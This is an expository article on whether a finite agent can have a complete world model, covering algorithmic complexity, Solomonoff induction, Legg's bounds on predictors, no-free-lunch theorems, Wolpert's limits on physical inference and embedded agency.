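# Whether a finite agent can have a complete model of the world, and how learned world models can be checked

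## What a world model is and what it would take for one to be complete

A world model is any part of an agent or program that predicts what will happen, or what would happen if the agent took some action. Engineers write some world models by hand, as equations or simulators. Others are learned world models, which a training process fits to data. Both kinds are far smaller than the world, which raises the questions of whether such a model could ever be complete and how to check what it gets right.

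A memorised street map is an everyday example of a world model. A driver can use it to work out where a left turn at the church and then the second right would lead, without making the trip. The map leaves out parked cars, trees and weather. Most of what it omits never matters to the driver, but once in a few years a burst water main blocks a street and the map gives the wrong answer.

The machine example is a neural network that predicts the next frame of a video from the frames so far and an action. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, an interview with two members of the team behind Google DeepMind's model Genie, the user presses a button for left, right or forward and the network calculates the next frame of the world. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the company's page for the current version, the starting point can be a text or an image, and the user then explores the resulting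 scene in real time. Robotics researchers use the same arrangement with a robot's movements in place of button presses. *DriftWorld* (2026), which presents one such model, sets it the task of drawing a sample from the probability distribution

$$P(\text{next } T \text{ images} \mid \text{recent images and next } T \text{ actions})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The model receives the robot's recent camera images and a list of $T$ proposed actions, and produces $T$ predicted images. Many futures may be possible, and the model draws one at random according to these probabilities.

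A world model differs from a language model mainly in what it predicts. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts what happens next in response to an agent's actions.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the term still has no universally accepted definition. Some people apply it to a video generator that makes realistic footage but takes no actions as input, while others consider even a small model that supports good planning too narrow to qualify. The survey proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data without necessarily allowing control. Both count under the broad definition, but a generator that takes no actions can only predict what will happen, not what would happen if an agent acted differently.

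### Four meanings of "complete"

People use "complete" in at least four senses when they ask whether a world model could be complete. The table applies each sense to a model of a town.

| Sense | What the model must get right | For a model of a town |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction | Every event, at every time and place | Every car, footstep and falling leaf |
| Complete laws | All the rules by which things change | How cars, people and weather behave, without their present positions |
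| Completeness for one agent's observations | Everything that one agent will ever observe | All that one driver will see and hear, and nothing behind closed doors |
| Sufficiency for a purpose | Whatever bears on a stated task | Which streets connect, for a driver who wants to reach the station |

"Complete model", without further qualification, means exact prediction.

Knowing every law of a world is not enough to predict it exactly. The laws do not specify the starting state, and even someone who knows both may be unable to work out what follows. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a short program that checks whether each even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes and halts if it finds one that is not. Anyone who reads the program knows every law of its tiny world, but reading it does not settle whether it ever halts, because it halts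 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Exact prediction does not require laws either. A list of every event that will ever occur would predict everything without stating a rule, but it could not answer questions about what would have happened if someone had taken a different road.

Completeness for one agent's observations is a weaker requirement than exact prediction, because the agent observes only part of what happens. A model could be complete in this sense but wrong about the far side of the Moon, if nothing there ever affects what the agent observes. Sufficiency for a purpose is usually weaker still, and much engineering work aims only for that. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other agents with bodies, defines a world model by its ability to predict how the "task-relevant aspects" of an environment change, and explicitly sets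 aside reconstructing a complete external world.

Much of the disagreement about complete models comes from switching between these senses. The cyberneticist Heylighen (1993), in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*, holds that the model inside any control system is "necessarily incomplete", but his reasons bear on different senses. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits what information a system can get, and the finite speed of light makes that information partly out of date when it arrives. Both limits count against exact prediction but not against complete laws, since a complete set of laws would include them. The principle of bounded rationality holds that a decision-maker never has all the information that the best decision requires. This counts against a model being sufficient for a purpose only when the purpose is the very demanding one of choosing optimally. Heylighen also argues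 that no system can represent itself completely, which counts against exact prediction of any world that contains the predictor. His most general argument is that a model as complex as its subject would take as long to run as the subject does, and so could not anticipate anything. Together these are good reasons to give up on exact prediction, but they leave a good deal of room for completeness in the other three senses.

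Missing detail in a model makes an agent's actions worse only if it would have changed the agent's choice, which depends on the task. For example, a driver can take the shortest route to the station with a map that shows no trees. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 post about embedded agents (agents that are physical parts of the world they model), leaves out this condition. The commenter argues that an agent will act sub-optimally if its model is not isomorphic to the world, that is, does not match it part for part. The argument relies on a theorem by Conant and Ashby, usually stated as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

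### Algorithmic complexity

In arguments about exact prediction, the usual measure of how large a model has to be is algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced it independently in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts.

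A program that prints a string of a million zeros can be much shorter than the string. It needs only the instruction to print zeros and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write in binary. But if the string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one containing the full list of tosses, so the string's complexity is about a million bits.

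Strings with some regularity lie between these extremes. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a formula for random sources that puts the complexity of a million tosses at roughly 811,000 bits if the coin lands heads three times in four. A model can exploit the bias, but the program must still include the remaining information toss by toss. A world that looks patternless may also have short laws. The digits of π, for example, look random in a simple count of how often each one appears. In Bédard's example, a sender needs more than 33 billion bits to transmit the first ten billion digits with a code based on these frequencies, but a one-line formula for π lets the receiver compute them all.

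The measure seems to depend on the programming language, but the dependence is limited. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is $m$ bits long. Someone who prefers the language LISP can write a translator from Java to LISP once, put it in front of the Java program, and print the same string with $m$ bits plus the length of the translator. The same works in reverse. So for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant $C$ such that

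$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C \quad \text{for every string } x,$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the complexities in the two languages. The constant may be large, and it matters less and less as strings get longer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds a warning. If the string comes first and the choice of language second, the difference can be anything at all, because one can always design a language in which that particular string is a single command. The complexity of one isolated string therefore means little until someone has fixed the language.

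No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general. Bédard's proof supposes that such a program exists and uses it to build another, which goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the complexity calculator and the surrounding instructions take 100,000 bits, and writing down the number one million adds about 40, then a program of some 100,040 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator cannot exist. (If it were longer than a million bits, a larger threshold would give the same result, since the number of bits needed to write the threshold grows only with its logarithm.) The value can still be approached from above. Any compression program, such as gzip, gives an upper limit on the complexity of a file, but as Grünwald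 and Vitányi point out, there is in general no way to tell whether the best limit so far is close to the true value. A scientist who has failed to find a short model of some data therefore usually cannot conclude that there is none.

Most strings have no short description, and the proof is a matter of counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than $k$ bits must itself have fewer than $n-k$ bits, and the number of such programs is

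$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-k-1} = 2^{\,n-k} - 1.$$

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ bits, however long the strings are. That is fewer than one in 1,024 for $k = 10$ and fewer than one in a million for $k = 20$.

Suppose someone writes the whole history of a world as a string of bits. A model that reproduces the history exactly is then a program that prints the string, and for nearly all possible histories no such program is much shorter than the string itself. So no method can find a small exact model for every possible world. Our world may still have one, because this argument gives every string equal weight and the world we observe is very unlike a typical string. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* points out that people compress photographs and recordings every day, which is possible because these files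 have structure that white noise lacks. The argument also applies only to exact reproduction. A map good enough for reaching the station can be small even if the town's full history is incompressible.

### Solomonoff induction

If the true rule behind a sequence is unknown, one natural idea is to consider all the rules at once. Solomonoff induction does this for every hypothesis that a computer could run. Each hypothesis $\mu_i$ assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and each receives a positive starting weight $w(i)$, which in the usual version roughly halves with every extra bit in the length of the program. The predictor adds up the weighted probabilities,

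$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x),$$

and forecasts the next symbol from the total. As observations come in, hypotheses that gave them high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The guarantees are strong. If any computable hypothesis in the mixture is the true source of the data, then with probability 1 the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The mixture also never falls far behind any of its members. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's error by the logarithm (base 2) of one over the probability it gave to what actually happened, summed over the whole sequence. On this measure the mixture's total exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log w(i)$, so a hypothesis with a starting weight of 1/1,024 can never be more than ten bits ahead.

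This would be close to completeness for one agent's observations, at least in the long run and for a computable world, if anyone could build it. Nobody can. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any computable predictor, ask it for the probabilities of the next bit, and always continue the sequence with a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is itself computable, and the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. (A theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg goes further and ties the complexity of the sequences a predictor can learn to the predictor's own length.)

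Solomonoff induction therefore serves as an ideal, but its usefulness as one is disputed. Its defenders treat it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg is sceptical because any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, and any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* says that calling practical methods approximations is like saying that a strong chess player approximates consulting all possible players and weighting their moves by past results. Another commenter replies that practical chess programs do cut down an ideal search of every line of play, and play well because of it. This second commenter and Sterkenburg can both be right, since the chess example shows that a truncated ideal may work well, while Sterkenburg's objection is that the ideal alone does not determine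 how to truncate it.

### Verification and validation

If a finite model has to leave things out, its users need to know which of its answers to trust. They can check through verification, which means proving that a property follows from a stated model, and through validation, which means testing by observation whether the model matches the world.

Someone could trace every route from the airport to the station on a street map and verify that each one crosses one of three bridges. If the mapmaker left out a fourth bridge, the proof would still be correct for the map but might not hold for the town. Validating the map requires driving the streets and comparing them with it. If a hundred streets match, that is evidence about those streets on those days, and some evidence that the mapmaker was careful, but it doesn't prove that the map is right about a street nobody visited.

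The same division applies to the network that predicts video frames. An engineer might prove that the network's output stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated range, but only comparison with recordings can show whether the predicted frames match what a camera would record. The comparison also has to test more than realism. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of a user who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower where there had been empty sky. Each frame might look realistic, so a test of realism alone would miss the fault. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point about robots: a plausible prediction does not establish that the model responds faithfully to actions or that its forecasts help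 in making decisions.

A proof about a model applies to the world only if something connects the two. One such connection is a sound abstraction, a simplified model that allows everything the system can do according to a more detailed description, and possibly more. Even then, someone has to check by observation whether the detailed description fits the actual system.

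## The argument that a simple predictor cannot predict every complex sequence

Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that an ordinary program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. This is true even if the program has unlimited time, memory and data.

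In Legg's setting a predictor is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs a guess for the next bit. It must give an answer for every possible string. The standard for success is generous. A predictor $p$ *learns to predict* a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\dots$ if there is some point $m$ after which every guess is right:

$$p(x_1 \dots x_n) = x_{n+1} \quad \text{for every } n \ge m.$$

A predictor meets this standard if it makes only finitely many errors, even if it makes a billion of them and nobody knows when the last one has happened. A predictor that fails keeps making errors forever.

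These sequences are infinite, and the complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out bit by bit. Legg considers only computable sequences, those that some program can write. No program can learn to predict any other kind, because a program that learns a sequence makes only finitely many errors, and correcting those by hand would give a program that writes the sequence.

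Every computable sequence has a predictor that is not much longer than the program that generates the sequence. The predictor counts the bits seen so far, runs that program until it produces the next bit, and outputs that bit. The difficulty is in learning to predict many different sequences with one program.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

For every predictor there is a computable sequence that it never gets right, not even once. To build the sequence, ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite bit. Then show it that bit, ask for the next guess, and again write the opposite:

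$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{nothing}), \quad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \quad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2), \ \dots$$

Take the rule "guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 on a tie". The construction then goes as follows.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit of the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The defeating sequence is 101010..., which a child could continue, and the majority rule gets every bit of it wrong.

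The sequence is never much more complex than the predictor it defeats. A program that writes it needs a copy of the predictor and a few instructions: run the predictor on the bits so far, flip its guess, write the result, repeat. The same instructions work for every predictor, so there is a constant $c$ such that

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c,$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as $p$. If the extra instructions take 300 bits, then a predictor of 5,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 5,300. Hilary Putnam's argument against a computable universal predictor uses the same construction. Legg's contribution was to keep track of the sizes.

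Adding the missing pattern to the predictor does not solve the problem. The new program predicts the defeating sequence for as long as the data fit it, and switches permanently to the old predictor at the first mismatch. It learns everything the old predictor learned, plus the defeating sequence. But the new program is also a predictor, so it has a defeating sequence of its own, and so does every later program repaired in the same way. Sterkenburg points out that the argument still works if the predictor can consult a source that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Computing the defeating sequence then requires the same source, but the predictor still fails on it.

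### How large a powerful predictor must be

Legg's main theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose a predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It does not learn its own defeating sequence $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. But the complexity of $\omega$ is at most $K(p) + c$. Putting the two together gives

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c, \quad \text{so} \quad K(p) > n - c.$$

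A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language.

This bound is nearly exact, since Legg also describes a predictor of roughly $n$ bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Of all the programs with $n$ bits or fewer, some number $h$ write bits forever and the rest eventually stop writing. The predictor has $h$ built in. To guess the bit after the first $k$, it runs all the programs in parallel until $h$ of them have each written $k+1$ bits. Without $h$, it could wait forever for a program that had stopped writing. It then picks the first program, in a fixed order, whose first $k$ bits match the data, and outputs that program's next bit. Once $k$ is large enough, only the $h$ endless programs get that far, and every wrong one has already failed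 to match the data.

Writing down $h$ takes at most about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 1,021 bits for $n = 1{,}000$, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. But no general method can calculate $h$. If a fixed program could calculate $h$ from $n$, the predictor would only need to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and would be far smaller than the theorem allows. So predictors of the right size exist, but the proof does not show how to write one.

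A single sequence can also demand a large predictor. A small example shows how. Alongside the majority rule, take an alternation rule that always guesses the opposite of the last bit (and 0 at the start). Now combine them in a program that follows whichever rule has made fewer errors so far, with the majority rule deciding ties. The sequence that defeats this combined program is

$$1\ 00\ 111\ 000\ 111\ 000\ \dots$$

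At every step the rule in charge makes an error, so neither rule stays ahead for long, and both end up wrong on four of every six bits. Legg applies the same construction to all predictors shorter than $n$ bits at once. The combined program needs about $n$ bits, mostly to store the number of such predictors. The sequence it generates therefore has a complexity of about $n$, yet no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn it.

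The argument also applies to limits on time and memory, because each bit of the defeating sequence takes one run of the predictor and one bit flip, which requires almost no computation. A predictor that is both short and fast therefore fails on some sequence that is both short to describe and fast to produce. For example, a program that learns every sequence that a 10,000-bit program can write at a million steps per bit must be longer than about 10,000 bits or take more than about a million steps per guess.

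### Forecasts in the form of probabilities

Putnam's construction also works against predictors that give probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, instead of single guesses. At each step, it writes the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. As Legg notes, the predictor then does no better than random guessing.

The statistician Philip Dawid had found a related limit in a 1985 comment on *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985). Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Dawid observed that for any statistical forecasting system there are sequences on which its forecasts are not calibrated. Suppose it rains on exactly the days when the forecast chance of rain is below one half. Every day with a low forecast is then wet and every other day is dry, whatever method the forecaster uses. Legg points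 out that Dawid did not measure the complexity of these sequences. Legg also cites V. V. V'yugin's later proof that an efficient randomised procedure can produce sequences that, with high probability, no computable forecasting system predicts.

Probabilistic learners have strong guarantees when the true source of the data is among their hypotheses. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) collect several of these for Bayesian learners, which, like Solomonoff induction, reweight their hypotheses as data arrive. They measure error by adding up, over all time, the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. If the true source starts with weight $w$ and the learner averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, the expected total error is at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a starting weight of 1/1,024,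 that is just under 7. If the learner instead follows the single hypothesis with the greatest current weight, the bound is $21/w$, or 21,504 in the same example, although the actual error is often much smaller.

These guarantees no longer hold if the true source is missing from the set, and Legg and colleagues warn that Bayesian learning can then fail dramatically. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis, but a computer can only approximate its predictions, with no indication of how good the current approximation is. So a learner that a computer can actually run has to leave out some computable sources, and its guarantees do not cover those.

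### What nobody can prove about a powerful predictor

The bound on size also limits what people can prove about predictors. Suppose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check, proves only true statements. Legg shows that there is some number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, the system contains no proof that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, even though such predictors exist. Legg estimates that $m$ is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

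The argument resembles one that Gregory Chaitin used to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose there were a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. A short program could then find such a predictor by going through all possible proofs in order, stopping at the first one that establishes this property for some predictor, and printing that predictor. The program has to contain the axioms, the search instructions and the number one million. Say these take 5,000 bits in total. The predictor would then have a description of only 5,000 bits, but the theorem on size requires about a million. So there is no such proof.

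Stronger axioms can raise the limit, but by the same calculation, a system that can certify a predictor at level $n$ needs axioms that take roughly $n$ bits to describe. These axioms would be about as complex as the predictor they are used to certify, and someone would need a reason to believe them.

Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that mathematics cannot be used to find the most powerful ones. The second conclusion is a little stronger than the theorem supports, because someone could write such a predictor without being able to prove how powerful it is. The theorem only concerns the claim that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to some complexity. It does not prevent an engineer from proving narrower claims, such as that a network's output stays within a stated range, or that a predictor learns every sequence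 of some particular kind.

A similar gap between truth and proof appears when a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) starts from a formal system and constructs a set of possible labelling rules that is learnable if and only if the system is consistent (free of contradictions). Each rule labels every whole number 0 or 1, and it may use 1 only for numbers that encode a contradiction, meaning a pair of theorems where one is the negation of the other. If the system is consistent, there are no such numbers, so the only rule in the set is "always answer 0", which is trivial to learn. If the system is inconsistent, there are infinitely many such numbers, their labels can follow any pattern, and no fixed amount of data is enough to learn the rule.

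By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this set is learnable. Caro also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether it is learnable. But Caro designed these sets for these proofs, and many ordinary sets of rules have well-known proofs of learnability.

### From the theorem to a claim about the world

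Legg's theorem is about predictors that learn all the sequences up to some complexity. It does not show that only a complex predictor can predict a complex sequence or, more loosely, that finite minds can only approximate complex systems, though people sometimes cite it for these claims. Legg's paper shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences at every level of complexity. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by only zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but the rule "always guess 0" makes no errors after the first million bits.

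All the complexity in that example is at the start, which may make it unconvincing. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), gives a better example, in which a block of a million random bits repeats forever. From any point in the sequence, the rest still has a complexity of about a million bits. Yet one short program learns it, along with every other sequence that eventually repeats. The program checks possible starting points and block lengths in order, takes the first combination that fits the data, and predicts that the block will keep repeating. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong and hardly any after that.

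To do this, the short program has to read a million bits of history. Legg's measure counts the length of the program but not the data it reads. This matters for learned world models, which may be very large even if the code that trained them is short. By Legg's measure, a short training program together with a long record of observations can count as a simple predictor. The theorem therefore does not show that better predictions require a larger trained network. When a sequence does require a complex predictor, Legg says the extra complexity is information that cannot be obtained by observing the sequence, however long the observation.

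Sequences of that kind are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short program learns every sequence for which some program outputs the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the short program runs every program of $n$ bits or fewer for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data and continues past it. For $n = 50$ this takes up to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps, so the method is unusable in practice, though it predicts well if time is unlimited.

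Any sequence too hard for this program must therefore need at least $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit, for infinitely many values of $n$. At $n = 300$, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps. Legg adds that the result still holds with a limit that grows much faster than $2^n$, and describes the remaining sequences as practically impossible to compute. It is hard to see how any physical process could produce one, and a finite universe would not contain infinite sequences at all.

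If the predictor has unlimited time, the sequences that make the theorem true are ones that the world probably never produces. The version with time limits is more relevant in practice, because a short, fast predictor then fails on a sequence that is also short to describe and fast to produce. Legg suggests that a realistic theory would limit both the predictor and the process that generates the data, and consider how quickly the predictor learns, but he expects this to be much harder to analyse.

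### No free lunch

Legg's theorem does not show how often a predictor would come across a sequence that it cannot learn. A group of results from the 1990s known as the no-free-lunch theorems, by David Wolpert and others, seems to give a discouraging answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every one of the 128 rules does equally well overall:

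| Wrong guesses out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

If all 8 histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including rules that seem absurd. Wolpert took theorems of this kind to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. A later paper, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), argues that these theorems can compare only the expected performance of two algorithms, each considered in isolation.

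The weak point is the assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under this assumption, the past carries no information about the future, so nobody can learn from it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for the last 1,000 years, which under this assumption is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

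Lattimore and Hutter prefer to follow Occam's razor and give more weight to problems with short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does. They consider a large collection of items, each with one of two labels, and a learner that has seen all but a fixed number of the labels. They prove that, with these weights, some algorithm has an expected error below one half on the unseen labels. The advantage in their proof comes from the case in which every item has the same label, which is simple enough to keep a fixed share of the weight however large the collection grows. They call the result "extremely weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data.

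Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified the equal weights, but they keep a weaker claim that does not depend on those weights. Any learning rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves several results of this type for predictors of infinite binary sequences. For every method, there is another that succeeds only where the first fails. The majority rule and the alternation rule are such a pair, since the alternation rule learns only sequences that end in strict alternation, and the majority rule makes infinitely many errors on all of those. Belot also shows that for every method there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more, so no method is best. For every method in Belot's setting, failure is "incomparably more common" than success.

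Legg's theorem also does not assume equal weights, so the objection to Wolpert does not affect it. But it shows only that a defeating sequence exists, not whether anyone will ever encounter it. Belot's comparison has a similar limitation, because it counts possible sequences, most of which may never occur. Concluding that a finite mind can only approximate the complex systems around it requires a further premise about which systems the world contains.

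Some processes in nature may not be computable, in which case no program could learn all of them exactly, whatever its size. Sterkenburg finds the opposite view, that nature is computable, hard to evaluate. Legg argues in his thesis that everything in physics so far is computable, so a computable approximation would be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations even if the universe as a whole turned out not to be computable. On that view, being unable to predict exactly might make little practical difference.

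Another candidate is that the world contains opponents. Someone who has a copy of a predictor and enough computing time to run it can produce the defeating sequence on purpose. In a game where one player hides a coin in the left or right hand and the other guesses, a guesser who always follows the majority rule will lose every round to an opponent who has worked out the rule. Such opponents are realistic in games, fraud and warfare, but not in weather forecasting, because the weather does not depend on the forecast. Legg's thesis treats stock market predictions as also having no effect on the outcome, but only if the investor is not wealthy enough to move prices.

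## The argument that an agent inside the world cannot model all of it

Legg's theorem treats a predictor as something that reads a sequence from outside. A real predictor is a physical part of the world it predicts, so a complete model would have to predict the predictor's own answers, its memory and the heat from its processor, along with everything else. Two arguments against complete models start from this fact. The first concerns questions about the predictor's own answers and applies to predictors of any size. The second is that a part of the world has less memory and computing power than the whole.

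### Questions about the predictor's own answer

Early in the nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate with all of it. For this intellect, now called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". If the demon were part of the universe and had to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this be no?", either answer would be wrong. Saying yes would mean that its answer is no, and saying no would mean that its answer is not no.

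The computer scientist David Wolpert turned this puzzle into a theorem about every physical device that predicts, observes or remembers, in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). The theorem starts from the set $U$ of all histories that the laws of a universe allow, each covering the whole universe for all time. For example, someone asks a forecaster at 10 a.m. about the sky at noon, and the forecaster answers at 11. The question and the answer are both arrangements of matter in the forecaster's brain or computer, so they depend on which history is the actual one, as does the sky at noon.

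Wolpert therefore describes a device by two functions of the history $u$. The setup $X(u)$ covers the question and any data or programs the device starts with. The answer $Y(u)$ is yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. The quantity in question, such as the sky at noon, is a third function, $\Gamma(u)$. The device *infers* this quantity if, for every value $\gamma$ that it can take, some setup $x$ guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is it $\gamma$?":

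$$\text{in every history } u \text{ with } X(u) = x, \quad Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma.$$

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three possible histories. If the quantity is the sky at noon, it looks like this:

| History | Question in the setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | yes | clear |
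| b | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |

The device is right in all three histories, so it infers the sky. The definition is lenient, since the device can get the second question right without forecasting. That question comes up in only one history, and the sky happens to be clear in that one. A device that fails even this test has no reliable way to answer.

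Every device fails it for some quantity. Let the quantity be the device's own answer, so that $\Gamma = Y$. To infer it, the device needs a setup for the question "Is your answer no?", and in every history with that setup the following must hold:

$$Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff Y(u) = \text{no}.$$

No history satisfies this, so there is no such setup.

The question does not have to mention the demon's answer. Suppose we ask the demon a question at 10 and it answers at 11. We take every possible state of the universe at 11 in which the demon is answering yes, and use the laws of physics to work out the state each one leads to at noon. We then ask, "Will the state of the universe at noon be outside this set of noon states?" This is a question about where particles will be at noon. But if the laws never lead from two different states to the same one, as in classical mechanics, the universe will be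 in the set exactly when the demon has said yes, so either answer is wrong.

Giving the demon more information does not help. Wolpert points out that its program could even contain the correct answer. The demon could have "yes" stored in memory as the correct answer, but only in histories where it goes on to answer "no". The theorem therefore limits the answers a device can give, whatever information it holds.

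The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or any particular laws of physics, and it holds even in a universe with finitely many possible states. It also puts no limit on computing power, so it covers devices that could solve problems no computer can solve. Laplace couldn't avoid the result by adding a second demon for the questions the first can't answer correctly, and an overseer to choose between them. The three together form one device, and there is a question that this device can't answer correctly either.

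The theorem rules out exact prediction by a device inside the universe. The demon fails even when it knows every law, so its failure does not show that a law is missing. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* reports a suggestion by the physicist Philippe Binder that, because of the theorem, physicists looking for unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". The theorem does not support this if the theory is meant to be a complete set of laws.

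### Two predictors that predict each other

A second device can often answer the question that the first cannot. For example, someone who understands how the demon works might correctly predict that it will say no. However, Wolpert proves that two devices cannot each infer the other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

Wolpert illustrates this with two people called Bob and Alice. Bob has to say whether Alice is answering yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. There are four possible outcomes:

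| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Bob |
| yes | no | Alice |
| no | yes | Alice |
| no | no | Bob |

Bob is right only if the two answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them is always wrong. If each could infer the other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to these questions. Any two setups can occur together, so both would be right in some history, which is impossible.

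Bob may still be able to predict all of Alice's answers if Alice cannot predict all of his. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

### How much smaller an agent is than its world

Wolpert's theorem applies even to a demon with unlimited memory, but real agents also have to fit their models into a small part of the world. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much information the observable universe could hold and how many elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, it could have performed since the big bang. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, and its maximum entropy limits the number of bits it can store. For comparison, Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate for all the computers in the world in 2001.

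| | Observable universe | All computers in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in bits | $10^{90}$ | $10^{21}$ |
| Operations | $10^{120}$ since the big bang | $10^{31}$ in two years |

Lloyd's figure for storage rises to $10^{120}$ bits if gravity can store information too, though an accurate count would need a quantum theory of gravity. The figures for computers are now old, but even if storage had grown a millionfold since 2001, it would still be $10^{63}$ times too small to hold $10^{90}$ bits. Storage would have to double about 229 times to get from $10^{21}$ bits to $10^{90}$, and the resulting computer would consist of every particle in the observable universe.

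According to Lloyd, the numbers for the universe are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate all of it accurately. An agent that is only part of the universe cannot have that much computing capacity. It also cannot have a separate internal state for every possible state of the universe, because $M$ bits of memory allow only $2^M$ states and a universe of $N$ bits has $2^N$. These limits rule out simulating everything step by step, but a description of the universe could be much smaller than the simulation, just as a short program can generate the endless digits of π.

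### Why the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses

Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learners hold only if the true world is one of their hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an agent smaller than its world cannot meet this condition. An agent larger than its world could store an exact model of every world it might be in. A smaller agent may be unable to store even one, and a model of every detail of the world would also have to include every detail of the agent. A smaller agent is still guaranteed never to predict much worse than its best hypothesis, but it loses other guarantees, including that its probabilities are calibrated.

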